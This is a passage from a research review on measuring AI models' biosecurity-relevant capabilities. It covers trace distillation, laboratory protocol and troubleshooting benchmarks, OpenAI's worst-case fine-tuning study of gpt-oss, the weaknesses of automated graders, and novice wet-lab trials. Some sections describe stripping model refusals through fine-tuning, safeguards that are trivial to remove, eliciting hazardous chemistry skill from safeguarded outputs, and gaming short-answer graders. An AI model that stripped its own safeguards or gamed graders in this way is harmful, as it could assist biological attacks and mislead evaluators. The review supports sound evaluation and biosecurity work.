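Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) did this with long mathematical traces in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*. Their "behavioral hypothesis" is that such training helps mainly by teaching structured patterns of reasoning, and much less through memorising correct facts about particular problems.

They first tested whether the traces need to be right. They had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model write 16 solutions to each of 3,000 mathematics problems. A checking program sorted these 48,000 solutions into 22,222 with the correct final answer and 25,778 with a wrong one. They then trained one set of student models only on the correct solutions and another only on the wrong ones.

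The students trained on wrong solutions did almost as well as those trained on correct ones, reaching 97.7% of their accuracy across five mathematics benchmarks. That comparison slightly overstates how much they learned, because it includes the accuracy students had before training. Their improvement from training was 94.7% as large. Qwen3-4B rose from 19.1% to 42.8% with correct solutions and to 43.2% with wrong ones. The gap was largest for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which rose from 17.5% to 29.2% with correct solutions and to 26.7% with wrong ones, about four fifths of the gain.

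Two further comparisons tested the hypothesis more directly. In one, the researchers tested students on the same problems they had trained on. A student that had memorised wrong solutions should give wrong answers to those problems, but Qwen3-4B improved by 21.5 points after training on wrong solutions, compared with 23.3 points after training on correct ones.

In the other, the team trained students only on problems they could already solve. It kept the problems that a student answered correctly in at least seven of eight attempts (444 for an 8-billion-parameter model and 643 for a 14-billion-parameter one) and sampled many solutions to each. Training on these problems improved the benchmark scores about as much as training on the random set of 3,000. The students had little to learn about these particular problems, so the gain must have come from something more general. The variety of problems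 did not matter much either, since students trained on 500 problems with many solutions each did as well as students trained on 16,000 problems with a few solutions each.

#### Gains in reliability and gains in reach

The scores for repeated attempts are evidence that the students already had much of what they needed. Qwen3-4B solved 62.8% of problems at least once in 16 attempts before training and 69.6% after. Its average score on a single attempt rose from 19.1% to 42.8%. Training more than doubled the model's reliability but added only about 7 points to the share of problems it could solve at all, although some of the successes in 16 attempts are luck.

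How much such a gain helps a user depends on how quickly and easily the user can check an answer. Someone with a program that tests each attempt could have got most of the benefit by repeatedly asking the model before this training. Reliability on the first attempt matters much more to someone whose every attempt takes weeks at a laboratory bench.

#### Science questions after mathematics training

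Student models trained only on mathematics also improved on GPQA Diamond, a hard set of graduate-level science questions. Qwen3-4B's score rose from 16.2% to 29.6% after training on correct solutions and to 31.5% after training on incorrect ones. Mathematical traces contain very little biology or chemistry, so these gains are good evidence that a science score can rise without new scientific knowledge.

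Part of the gain is probably the model learning to give a valid answer, since a score of 16.2% is worse than blind guessing. After the earlier correction for guessing, 31.5% corresponds to knowing about 9% of the answers. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct started at 24.5%, close to chance, and reached about 32% with either kind of solution. Qwen2.5-7B did not improve.

Yu, Liang and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B on traces about science questions. It scored 34.8% on GPQA Diamond after training on correct traces and 36.4% after training on wrong ones, about 5 points above the students trained on mathematics. The extra points might come from scientific content in the traces, but the two training sets also differ in other ways, and the students trained on wrong traces again did no worse than those trained on correct ones.

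#### What counts as a flawed trace

The main weakness of this evidence is that the researchers sorted solutions by final answer alone, and they acknowledge that many of the wrong ones were nearly right. The solution in their printed example correctly notices that the terms of a long product cancel. Its only mistake is to start counting at 2 instead of 1, which gives $503/2$ instead of 502.

A slip like this gives a student no false fact to memorise that would damage its answers to other problems, whereas a trace in chemistry or medicine can state a false general fact that a student could learn and repeat. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether students absorb facts, true or false, from traces in fields that depend on factual knowledge. Yu, Liang and colleagues call for experiments that separate arithmetic slips from other kinds of error, and note that their students had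 at most 14 billion parameters.

### Better answers and worse steps in medicine

Medical questions are a harder test because each step of the reasoning usually depends on a specific fact. In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on traces that a stronger DeepSeek model wrote for questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. They then checked the answers and the written steps separately. They had another model, Kimi-K2.6, judge each step as right, wrong or uncertain, and told it to ignore the step's tone and confidence.

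Training raised the student's accuracy from 74.7% to 84.4% when the researchers took the most common answer from 64 attempts. But the share of wrong steps in its reasoning also rose, from 30.6% to 50.3%, compared with 17.3% in the teacher's own traces. Even on questions the student answered correctly both before and after training, the share rose from 22.1% to 37.5%. A clinical expert judged 150 steps without knowing which model had written them, and found 27.4% of the student's steps wrong before training and 40.7% after, compared with 2.4% of the teacher's. The exact percentages depend on the judge, but every judge in the study found an increase.

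Training turned 159 wrong majority answers into right ones and 40 right ones into wrong ones. In most of the 159 cases, the right option had already been the untrained student's second choice, so training mostly changed which of the options it was already considering the student picked. This agrees well with the idea that traces help a student use knowledge it has. But wrong steps also rose, because the student had learned to write like an expert without the expert's facts. Someone who reads the explanation to act on it may get worse help from the student with the higher score.

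Mistral-7B is an exception to this pattern. It began with much lower accuracy and many more wrong steps than the other students, and training on the teacher's traces improved both. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the traces gave this weaker model competence it had lacked. What a student gains from the same traces therefore depends on how capable it was before training.

Two other medical studies suggest the same conclusion. In *Knowledge or Reasoning* (2025), a Qwen model already distilled on traces mostly about mathematics and code did worse in medicine than the plain model after both had further medical training. Strong general reasoning habits did not make up for whatever the distilled model lacked or had lost. *MedThink* (2026) notes that most methods for distilling medical reasoning never check whether the student has the knowledge it needs to apply the patterns it copies.

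### Scores on the trained task and on other tests

If students learn habits, those habits should carry over to tasks they did not train on. *Beyond the Answer*, whose method revises the student's own attempts, trained students on MuSiQue and tested them on that benchmark and two others, 2WikiMultiHopQA and HotpotQA. All three require combining facts from several passages of text. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers for Qwen3-8B.

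| Training on MuSiQue | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.2 | 51.6 | 50.3 |
| Correct answers only, no traces | 56.2 | 47.9 | 49.7 |
| The student's own traces, unedited | 42.6 | 52.1 | 51.2 |
| The student's traces, revised by a stronger model | 58.4 | 68.6 | 63.3 |

Training on answers alone raised scores by 22 points on MuSiQue, the trained task, and lowered them slightly on the other two. Training on unedited traces gave a much smaller gain on MuSiQue and left scores on the other two about the same. Comparing the methods only on MuSiQue would therefore have led to choosing the worse one for general use. In all four students, answers alone did better on MuSiQue and unedited traces did better on 2WikiMultiHopQA, though the comparison is not perfectly even because the unedited traces covered only 1,466 of the 4,000 training questions.

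An even clearer case comes from two students that saw identical revised traces. One learned to predict the whole text, with slightly more weight on the answer, while the other learned to predict only the answer that followed the trace. Learning to write the steps added about one point on MuSiQue, the task they trained on (58.4% versus 57.3%), and 27 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA, which was new to them (68.6% versus 41.7%).

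These questions come with the passages that contain the answer, so the tests measure reasoning over supplied facts rather than recall. Some of the gain over the untrained model also comes from learning the format, since a Qwen student that did not finish its answer within the length limit usually scored zero. Still, testing only on questions close to the training data can show a small gain and miss a broader one, so testers need both measurements.

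### How well supervised fine-tuning teaches facts

Supervised fine-tuning can teach facts. Tang and Yang made their teachers this way, and the teachers learned the five held-out tables perfectly. The teacher that scored 84.6% on questions about 2026 also learned by fine-tuning on the questions and answers, but the researchers tested it on the same set. Its score therefore shows that it memorised the answers, not that it can use the information in another setting.

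This kind of learning took a lot of repetition. The teachers of the invented facts had about 3 million tokens of practice on single queries, for tables with only 500 entries in total, and more practice on chains. A set of reasoning traces normally mentions most facts once or twice, while habits recur in every trace, so it can teach habits much more thoroughly than individual facts.

The teacher's knowledge is a second limit. In *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall*, He, Yen and colleagues (2026) took a 1-billion-parameter student already trained on 4 trillion tokens and continued training it on ordinary text, with and without distillation from a larger teacher's probabilities. With both versions of KL, distillation improved reasoning but slowed the learning of facts compared with ordinary training on the same text.

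Their explanation is that most of the facts a well-trained student still lacks are ones the teacher is also unsure of. By the start of this stage, the student had learned 67% of the test facts the teacher was most certain of and 5% of those it was least certain of. On the least certain facts, the teacher's guidance pushed the student towards the right answer about half as strongly as the text alone did. Tang and Yang's teachers were certain of every invented fact, which helps explain why forward KL worked so well there. After a further stage of standard training, the deficit shrank or disappeared for students of the larger teachers.

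The student's size may also matter. *Enhancing Reasoning Capabilities in SLMs with Reward Guided Dataset Distillation* (2025) reports that mathematical skill transferred very well to a student with 1.5 billion parameters, which beat its teacher, while scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, improved little. The paper links the small gain to the need to memorise many diverse facts and speculates that small models can store only a limited amount.

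Traces about a particular field fall between these cases because they contain both habits of reasoning and facts. The Trend Micro comparison is weak evidence that they also help more in that field than general traces do. Mathematical traces are therefore a poor guide to what a student would learn from thousands of traces about one narrow technical subject. The student is more likely to learn a fact the more often the traces repeat it.

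### Where gains should be large and where small

If students learn mainly reasoning habits, their gains should be large on tasks where they already have the relevant facts but answer unreliably, such as mathematics and exam questions on well-documented subjects. Gains should be small on tasks that depend on rare facts, which the student never learned and the teacher may not recall reliably. They should be smallest on tasks that depend on tacit knowledge, because a trace can pass on only what the teacher can write down.

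This offers only limited reassurance, because a student with web access can look in documents for facts it never learned, as the filtered models did in their open-book test. Reasoning habits may be what it needs to combine those facts, so better reasoning could matter more for such a student than a few extra stored facts.

A large gain on questions the untrained student never gets right would be one piece of evidence against the idea that traces pass on habits rather than facts. A tester could give the untrained student 64 attempts at each question, without answer options, and keep only the questions it always fails. If a student trained on traces then answered many of these correctly, and careful reasoning could not work out the answers, it must have learned facts.

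Another test would be to train two students on traces about a harmless subject, such as houseplant care, with identical reasoning but true statements in one set and false ones in the other. The hypothesis predicts that both students would score similarly on questions about that subject. If the student trained on false statements scored much lower, that would show that students do absorb facts from traces, which tests using near-correct mathematics solutions cannot show.

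A tester could also compare a student model's gains with and without reference documents. If training improves the student's use of facts, the gain should remain when the documents supply the facts. A gain that appears only when the student works from memory would suggest that the traces filled gaps in its knowledge.

Testing the prediction about tacit knowledge requires problems with unpublished solutions, such as failed experiments that a laboratory diagnosed but never wrote up. If distilled students improved as much on these as on exam questions, with the same inference budget as the untrained models, then either the traces contain more practical know-how than expected or good reasoning can partly replace it. Either way, a gain on a knowledge benchmark would be much stronger evidence of practical help than the experiments so far suggest.

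## Written protocol and troubleshooting tests in biology and chemistry

Some written tests already use laboratory problems whose solutions nobody has published, the kind needed to check whether a student model has gained practical know-how. Others use published procedures or have the model write a procedure from scratch.

### What these tests add to a quiz

A protocol is the written procedure for an experiment, including its materials, amounts, temperatures and times. Suppose a protocol for yoghurt says to boil the milk, stir in a spoonful of live yoghurt immediately, and keep the jar warm overnight, but in the morning the milk is still liquid. A multiple-choice question might ask which of four temperatures kills the bacteria in yoghurt. A protocol question gives the model the procedure and the result, and the model has to notice that the milk should have cooled before the live yoghurt was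 added.

Both questions depend on the same fact, but in the protocol question the model must also identify the step where that fact matters, among several correct steps. If the question has no answer options, the model can't raise its score by eliminating wrong answers, as it sometimes can on a multiple-choice test.

Diagnosing a failed experiment can be harder still, because every written step may be right. A cook making yoghurt might let the milk cool as instructed but use old yoghurt as the starter, or leave the jar by a draughty window. The model then has only the result to work from, and must propose several causes and choose which to check first.

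Writing a whole procedure is different again, because a single bad step can spoil all the others. If a procedure has $n$ steps that all have to be right, and the model gets each one right with probability $q$, independently of the rest, then

$$P(\text{procedure works}) = q^n.$$

A model that gets each step right 95% of the time writes a working 20-step procedure 36% of the time. At 99% per step, it does so 82% of the time. A marker who gave credit for each correct step would score the two models at 95% and 99%, and so would see little difference between them. Real procedures are more uneven, since a small error in one step may do no harm, and a user who recognises a mistake can correct it. Step-by-step correctness still matters a great deal for distilled students. The student that Jiang and colleagues trained on medical traces gave better exam answers while half the steps in its reasoning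 were wrong, so it would probably be a poor source of procedures.

### The main tests and how experts do on them

LAB-Bench is a collection of biology research tasks from FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory. Each of its protocol questions, called ProtocolQA, takes a commonly used published protocol, adds a serious error, and describes what happened when someone followed it. The model has to say how to fix the procedure. The original questions were multiple choice. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes how OpenAI turned 108 of them into short-answer questions, which are harder and closer to real use.

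OpenAI also gave the short-answer version to 19 scientists with doctorates and more than a year of laboratory experience. The median scientist scored 42%, and every model in the model card's comparison scored lower. The model card describes a second expert figure, 54%, as a consensus score, but the companion research paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), describes it as the score of an expert at the 80th percentile.

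Tests based on published protocols risk contamination, a problem that the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) also raises. OpenAI blocked certain websites so that models with web access could not look up the answers, but this does not address text that a model saw in training.

OpenAI built TroubleshootingBench after outside experts reviewing its plans for testing gpt-oss recommended an uncontaminated test of protocol debugging. Scientists with doctorates wrote out protocols that they had used in the lab and that are not available online. Anyone who had adapted a published method had to change at least several steps. For each protocol, the scientists wrote three questions, each based on an error in carrying out a step and describing the failed result. Many of the errors involve physical handling, such as how to break up a tissue sample. OpenAI kept 52 of the more than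 100 protocols submitted.

Twelve other experts answered one question per protocol. Their 80th-percentile score was 36.4%, roughly the third-best of the twelve, and every model OpenAI tested scored lower. On 52 questions, a score near that level has a standard error of almost 7 points, so the test can distinguish a weak model from a strong one but not two similar models.

OpenAI's other troubleshooting test is a multiple-choice set about tacit knowledge, which it wrote with Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy with experience of dangerous pathogens. They aimed to write questions that only people who worked in the field or had tried the procedure could answer. Some answers would require contacting a paper's authors. An expert at the 80th percentile scored 63%, and the experts' most common answer was correct 80% of the time. All the models scored between those two figures. Because someone was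 able to write down the answers, a test like this covers know-how that is rarely written down rather than know-how that can't be.

#### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) comes from SecureBio, a non-profit that works to reduce risks from new biotechnology. It covers laboratory troubleshooting in virology, and its full version includes images from lab work. Each question lists several statements, and the model must select all the correct ones. Human experts average 22%.

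That average looks low in part because the format gives no credit for partially correct selections. If each question has five statements and an expert independently judges each one correctly with probability $p$, the expected score is $p^5$. A score of 22% then corresponds to $p \approx 0.74$, which is a respectable rate for difficult judgements. Small improvements also look large, since raising $p$ from 0.74 to 0.80 raises the score from 22% to 33%.

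In *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable*, a blog post on American policy, Sophie cites a result in which OpenAI's reasoning model o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on questions about laboratory protocols. This is strong evidence that a model can match specialists at choosing among proposed explanations, but weaker evidence that it would think of the right one unprompted.

The table compares expert scores with those of gpt-oss-120b after OpenAI fine-tuned it to do as well as it could in biology.

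| Test | Form of answer | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | multiple choice | 63% (80th percentile), 80% (consensus) | between the two |
| Earlier SecureBio virology test | multiple choice | 40% (average) | above |
| Long-form questions on biological threats | long text, marked with a rubric | about 20% | above |
| ProtocolQA, short-answer version | short text | 42% (median), 54% (consensus) | below both |
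| TroubleshootingBench | short text | 36.4% (80th percentile) | below |

The fine-tuned model did better than typical experts when it had options to choose from, and worse when it had to name the fault itself. The tests also differ in difficulty and subject, so the options may not explain the gap, but the result fits the earlier argument that elimination can raise a score without a matching rise in practical skill. The expert baseline also changes from test to test. On the tacit-knowledge test, a reader could call the same score better than most experts or worse than experts, depending on which of the two expert figures they used.

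Long-form questions are the exception, since the model beat the experts on them without any answer options to choose from. A long answer earns marks for each relevant point, and a model can quickly write a lot of relevant text.

In all of these tests, a scientist who knew which details mattered wrote the descriptions of failed experiments. The scores are therefore likely to overstate how well a model would diagnose a novice's failed experiment from the novice's own description.

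### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, the model that later rewrote IBM's security training data, in August 2025. Because anyone can train an open-weight model further, the company tried to find out before the release how dangerous a skilled, well-funded attacker could make it. Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned a near-final version for biology and compared it with the unmodified model, three other open-weight models and the closed model o3.

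A version of o3 that does not refuse requests represented the most help an attacker could get from a closed model by evading its safeguards. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" capability level, which a model reaches in biology when it can give novices meaningful help towards making a known biological threat, beyond what they could get without it. A modified gpt-oss that scored below o3 would therefore be even further below that level.

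Fine-tuning raised several biology scores considerably. The biggest change was on the long-form questions about biological threats, where the released model scored about 0% and the fine-tuned one passed the expert baseline of 20%. The fine-tuned model scored one point above o3 on the tacit-knowledge test but below o3 on OpenAI's other biology tests, including both short-answer troubleshooting tests. Early experiments showed that the model trailed experts most at debugging protocols, so OpenAI added training data aimed at that skill, but the model still did not reach the expert level.

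SecureBio ran four more tests, including a text-only version of the VCT with 101 questions. Averaged over the four, the fine-tuned model scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web access. A score of around 40% on the VCT questions would have a standard error of about 5 points, so a 3 to 5 point lead on that test alone would be weak evidence of a real difference, though the four-test average is less noisy.

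#### Why the scores rose

The zero on the long-form questions came from refusals, not ignorance. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology model's improvement to removing refusals and to web browsing. Much of the rise therefore came from the model becoming willing to answer, or better at finding information, rather than from learning more biology.

The same confusion could affect any test of a distilled student on hazardous questions. If training on a teacher's traces weakens the student's refusals, its score will rise even if it has learned nothing new. A tester can avoid this by comparing the student with a version of the pre-distillation model that also doesn't refuse.

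Wallace and colleagues had the model answer the tacit-knowledge questions many times and took the most common answer, but this did not improve accuracy either. Experts, however, did much better as a group than almost any of them did alone. This is probably because experts have different gaps in their knowledge, which cancel out in a vote, while repeated attempts by one model share the same gaps.

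The weakness of gpt-oss-120b in troubleshooting was hard to predict from its general science scores. The released model scored 80.1% on GPQA Diamond, and specialists scored 65% on the full GPQA, although the two sets of questions differ. Yet the model scored below the median scientist on ProtocolQA.

Wallace and colleagues also looked for an effect of OpenAI's changes to gpt-oss's training data, which removed some hazardous text and roughly halved several biology datasets. But on biology tests gpt-oss did about as well as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut in this way. O'Brien and colleagues, who filtered more thoroughly and tested much smaller models, found a clear loss of knowledge, so cutting back the data on a subject evidently does not have the same effect as removing it.

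#### Comparison with other open models

On most of OpenAI's tests, the fine-tuned gpt-oss was the best of the open models, but often not by much. It roughly tied with Kimi K2 on tacit knowledge, was slightly ahead of DeepSeek on ProtocolQA, and was within the margin of error of all three rivals on the long-form questions. The exception was TroubleshootingBench, where both the original and the fine-tuned gpt-oss beat the other open models by a statistically significant margin.

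This comparison favoured gpt-oss, because OpenAI gave it web access and extra training and tested the rivals without either. When Wallace and colleagues tested the released model without web access, on most tests at least one other open model scored at or near its level. They concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add slightly to the biological capability already available.

The study is limited evidence about distillation because its biology model improved through reinforcement learning rather than by copying a teacher's traces. It also started from a strong reasoning model with little easy improvement left, so a weak student might gain more. Wallace and colleagues note that many harmful capabilities depend on combining knowledge about the world rather than on reasoning, so putting the filtered documents back might have raised scores further.

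### How graders can mislead

Experts are slow and expensive, so another model usually marks free-text answers. OpenAI used o1-preview to mark the long-form biology answers against detailed rubrics, after checking its marks with a biosecurity expert. GPT-4o marked the short answers to ProtocolQA.

Grading errors matter most for whole procedures, where an answer can look excellent and still fail. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin et al., 2026) tests two ways of grading written chemistry procedures. The first is a keyword rubric, which counts how many technical terms an answer shares with a list of those that appear often in strong models' answers, such as temperatures and reagents. In the second, a judge model divides the procedure into three or four sub-goals and scores the answer on each for accuracy, detail and coherence, relative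 to reference answers.

The team tested whether the graders noticed errors by having a model plant realistic mistakes in good answers, such as a changed temperature or steps in the wrong order. The rubric score fell for 10.5% of the planted mistakes, and the comparison score fell for 50.9%.

The rubric did poorly because it can miss steps that are in the wrong order. A bread recipe that puts the dough in the oven before it has risen contains all the same words as a good recipe. Rubrics also treat every mistake as equally serious, but in chemistry a temperature a few degrees off may slightly reduce the yield, while a badly chosen solvent may destroy all of the product.

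Kaunismaa and colleagues then checked the graders against specialists, who judged which answer in each of 120 pairs would be more effective. The comparison grader matched the specialists' choices 88% of the time, the rubric 75%, and always picking the longer answer 72%. The rubric's lead over length is about four pairs, which could easily be chance.

A grader can miss nine mistakes in ten and still agree with experts three quarters of the time. The answers here came from models of very different ability, and the stronger model probably wrote the longer and more technical answer in many of the pairs, so a crude grader could pick the one experts preferred without noticing any errors. That is much harder when the two answers are similar in length and vocabulary, as they may well be when a tester compares two versions of a distilled student.

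A third check used published procedures that experts had vetted. On the comparison grader's scale of 0 to 8, these scored 4.6, against 2.6 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.8 for the much weaker Llama 3.3 70B. On the rubric, however, Claude scored higher than the published procedures. Its answers contained 82% of the keywords, while the published procedures and Llama's answers each contained only about 40%.

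Because the keywords came from models' answers, the rubric gave more credit for writing like those models than for being correct. This is a serious problem for measuring distillation because a student learns to write like its teacher. Its score on a rubric built from answers by the teacher or a similar model would rise even if its procedures became no more reliable.

The comparison grader still missed about half the planted mistakes. It also tends to favour longer answers unless the tester controls for length, and the judge model can invent errors. Kaunismaa and colleagues also report that, in hazardous chemistry, a student model trained on a stronger model's output closed about 39% of the gap to that model. Because both graders missed so many errors, this result is better evidence that the student's written answers improved than that its procedures would work.

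Short answers are easier to mark, but a model can game them by listing every plausible cause of a failure and letting the marker find the right one. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar problem in marking short answers to web-search questions. The developers of Beam, a newer language model, gave no credit to answers much longer than the reference and dropped questions on which their judge model graded equivalent answers differently. For professional documents, they used one judge to check the work against the marking criteria and another to decide whether it achieved its purpose, then examined the tasks on which the two disagreed. A similar check on written protocols would show how often an answer meets the criteria but would still fail at the bench.

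### Open-weight models since the gpt-oss study

The comparison in Wallace and colleagues' paper began to go out of date before they had finished it. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out after SecureBio had finished its analysis, and OpenAI's follow-up tests found them competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss in biology. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, claims its newer Kimi K3 consistently outperforms some leading closed models in certain categories. Moonshot's example is rebuilding software projects, so the claim is not evidence about laboratory troubleshooting.

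The baselines have also risen. When OpenAI released gpt-oss, it was already treating ChatGPT Agent as having High capability in biology and chemistry. Wallace and colleagues warn that comparing each open release only with existing open models can hide a steady rise in capability. If ten releases in a row each scored 2 points above the best earlier model, each developer could truthfully say that its model added little, yet the tenth would score 20 points above the best model before the series. Testers therefore also need a fixed standard, such as the score of human experts.

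Few developers seem to be doing this kind of testing. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between 2025 and April 2026 in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*. Only one family met all four of the evaluation approaches they proposed, and most met none.

Researchers at RAND, an American policy research institute, tested several open-weight models for biosecurity risk. Steph Guerra, who leads its work on AI and biology, says the models' capabilities were "quite comparable to those of frontier models". Removing their safeguards was trivial, cheap and within reach of many capable actors. Her summary gives no scores and doesn't separate knowledge from troubleshooting, so the models could match closed ones on knowledge questions and still be worse at diagnosing a failed experiment.

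Developers can monitor how people use closed models, but not open-weight ones. According to CBS News, Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that people had used its Claude models "in ways that could support biological weapons development", and it banned and reported the accounts.

Guerra also cautions against reading too much into what a model can tell someone, because obtaining information is only "one small step" towards an attack. An attacker would still have to obtain materials, make and test the agent, and turn it into a weapon, facing technical, operational and motivational barriers throughout. She adds that testing the whole pathway is very hard, so researchers rely on snapshots of parts of it. Protocol and troubleshooting tests are snapshots of this kind.

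How much a snapshot matters depends on the attacker. RAND (2026) argues in its biosecurity strategy that cutting off information and materials may stop a lone person with few resources, while a state programme is more likely to respond to the cost of an attack or the chance of getting caught. A rise in an open model's troubleshooting score would probably matter most for people between these extremes, who have some laboratory skill and equipment but no experienced colleague to consult.

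Specialists disagree about how near the danger is. Guerra told Axios (*A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, 2026) that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". RAND's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that models available at the time already increased the risk. It calls for benchmarks that follow the structure of the task, so that testers can see whether a model guides its user through each element that success depends on. Such a test would expose a student model that writes most of a procedure well but gets one essential step wrong, an error that a keyword rubric would almost certainly miss.

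## Trials of whether AI help makes novices more capable

A novice in a laboratory has to notice a problem, ask about it, judge the reply and carry it out, and written tests leave out most of this. A researcher writing for METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, recalls that o3 outperformed most virologists on written questions, but that it remained unclear whether a novice could use such a model to do laboratory work they could not otherwise do.

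Two trials released in February 2026 tested whether help from 2025 AI models makes novices more capable. Novices in a real laboratory gained at most a modest advantage, while novices working at a computer did several times better with models than without.

### The wet-lab trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that the research group Active Site ran from June to August 2025 in a wet lab, a laboratory for hands-on work with cells and chemicals. An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots. The 153 participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. The trial offered 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, and participants attended 37 on average.

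Everyone first took a four-hour course on using AI models. The team then randomly assigned 76 people to work with the internet alone and 77 to work with the internet and any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, including o3 and, after its release in August, GPT-5. The models ran without the safety classifiers that companies use to screen out dangerous requests. For the internet group, the team blocked chatbots and the AI summaries in search results, and let people read online forums but not post questions.

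The five tasks were measuring small volumes accurately, growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a virus that does not cause disease, and measuring an amount of RNA. The middle three formed the "core sequence", which stood in for the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants got a goal for each task but no procedure. They had to pick the right materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones, and they could try as often as they liked. Each task had a criterion for full success and an easier milestone.

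The staff who tested the samples did not know which group had produced them. The team lowered the success threshold for the virus task after the study ended, but before anyone analysing the data knew who had been in which group. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, paid for part of the trial and had a representative on its advisory board. According to Hong and colleagues, the funders had no authority over the design.

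#### Completed tasks

The team chose completion of all three core tasks as the main measure in advance. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) and five of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%) completed all three. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from models cutting success by about three quarters to models more than doubling it. Two more successes in the model group would have given it a higher success rate than the internet group.

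The clearest benefit was in growing cells. In the model group, 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, which just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The model group also succeeded about six days earlier and needed fewer attempts. Among the 128 participants who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was wider, at 79.7% to 62.5%, and statistically significant. That result needs some caution because the team tested four tasks separately without adjusting for the number of tests, and excluding people who dropped out can make the randomly assigned groups less comparable.

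Since so few people finished the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five in one statistical analysis. In outline, it estimates

$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = a_j + s_i + b_j m_i,$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the chance that person $i$ completes task $j$, $a_j$ is how easy the task is, $s_i$ is the person's skill, and $m_i$ is 1 if the person had models and 0 otherwise. The effect of having models on task $j$ is $b_j$. The analysis assumes that these effects resemble one another to some degree, so a task with very few successes borrows information from the rest.

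The team estimated that models multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20% of novices could complete a task with the internet alone, about 28% would complete it with models, with a plausible range of 15% to 52%. The estimated probability that models help at all was 85.5%. The team chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the main measure, but it makes better use of the data.

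#### Progress through the steps

The team also divided the four tasks after pipetting into smaller steps and recorded how far each person got. The model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps, all but final success at assembling DNA. Active Site's own summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, describes the results as a positive trend.

The 21 out of 22 result is weaker evidence than it appears because the comparisons are far from independent. Nobody reaches the fifth step of a task without passing the fourth, so an early lead carries through to later steps. A separate analysis that took the order of the steps into account put the probability that models helped people get further at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. Models probably helped novices get started and go further, but the trial can't show whether those people would have finished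 with more time.

### What held the novices back

Hong and colleagues offer several explanations: the models gave wrong answers, participants had trouble getting good answers from them, and some of the work needs skills that text conveys poorly.

#### Wrong advice

Participants had little difficulty getting usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells. But for assembling DNA, the models had to analyse sequences and recommend specific pieces and reagents, and they often got these wrong. Participants with models submitted their first request for materials sooner than those with only the internet, but their requests were correct about as often.

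A later analysis gives these errors more weight. For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, published in November 2026 by the biosecurity group SecureBio with RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans examined the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. They looked closely at how participants chose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set, a step that needs no laboratory skill.

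Poor lab technique may have been a smaller obstacle than the original count suggested. By that count, 56 of the 60 people in the model group who requested materials had asked for the right ones, but only 12 completed the task. Many of the 56, however, had requested several pieces, only some of them right. According to the notebooks, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and another four used the wrong method. Only 29 had a plan that could have worked, so the success rate at the bench may have been as high as 41% (12 of 29) instead of 21% (12 of 56).

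If the other 31 had also started with a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 of the 77 people in the group would have completed the task. This estimate is probably too high, because people who chose correctly may also have been better at lab work. Still, it is good evidence that much of the failure came from a lack of correct information, which a more accurate model could fix.

#### Asking the right questions

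People in the model group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but their total use over the study ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens. Two in five never uploaded a picture, although a photograph of a dish of cells might give a model information that a novice would not think to mention.

Neither heavier use of the models nor uploading more pictures predicted success at growing cells, the only task with enough successes for this analysis. Hong and colleagues take this as evidence against a simple relationship in which more help from models brings better results. The evidence is weak, though, because participants chose how much to use the models. People whose cells keep dying have more reason to ask for help, which would hide a real benefit. The estimate was also too imprecise to rule out a sizeable benefit or a small harm.

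Novices also have trouble judging a model's answers. An expert can spot an implausible reagent, ignore it and ask a sharper question, but a novice may not know that anything is wrong until the experiment fails. Between weeks two and eight, people with models came to think the models helped them less, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

#### Skills that text conveys badly

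Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstration teaches some skills better than text does, such as keeping a sample free of contamination or telling healthy cells from sick ones by eye. The comparison slightly disadvantages the models because people divided their use among several.

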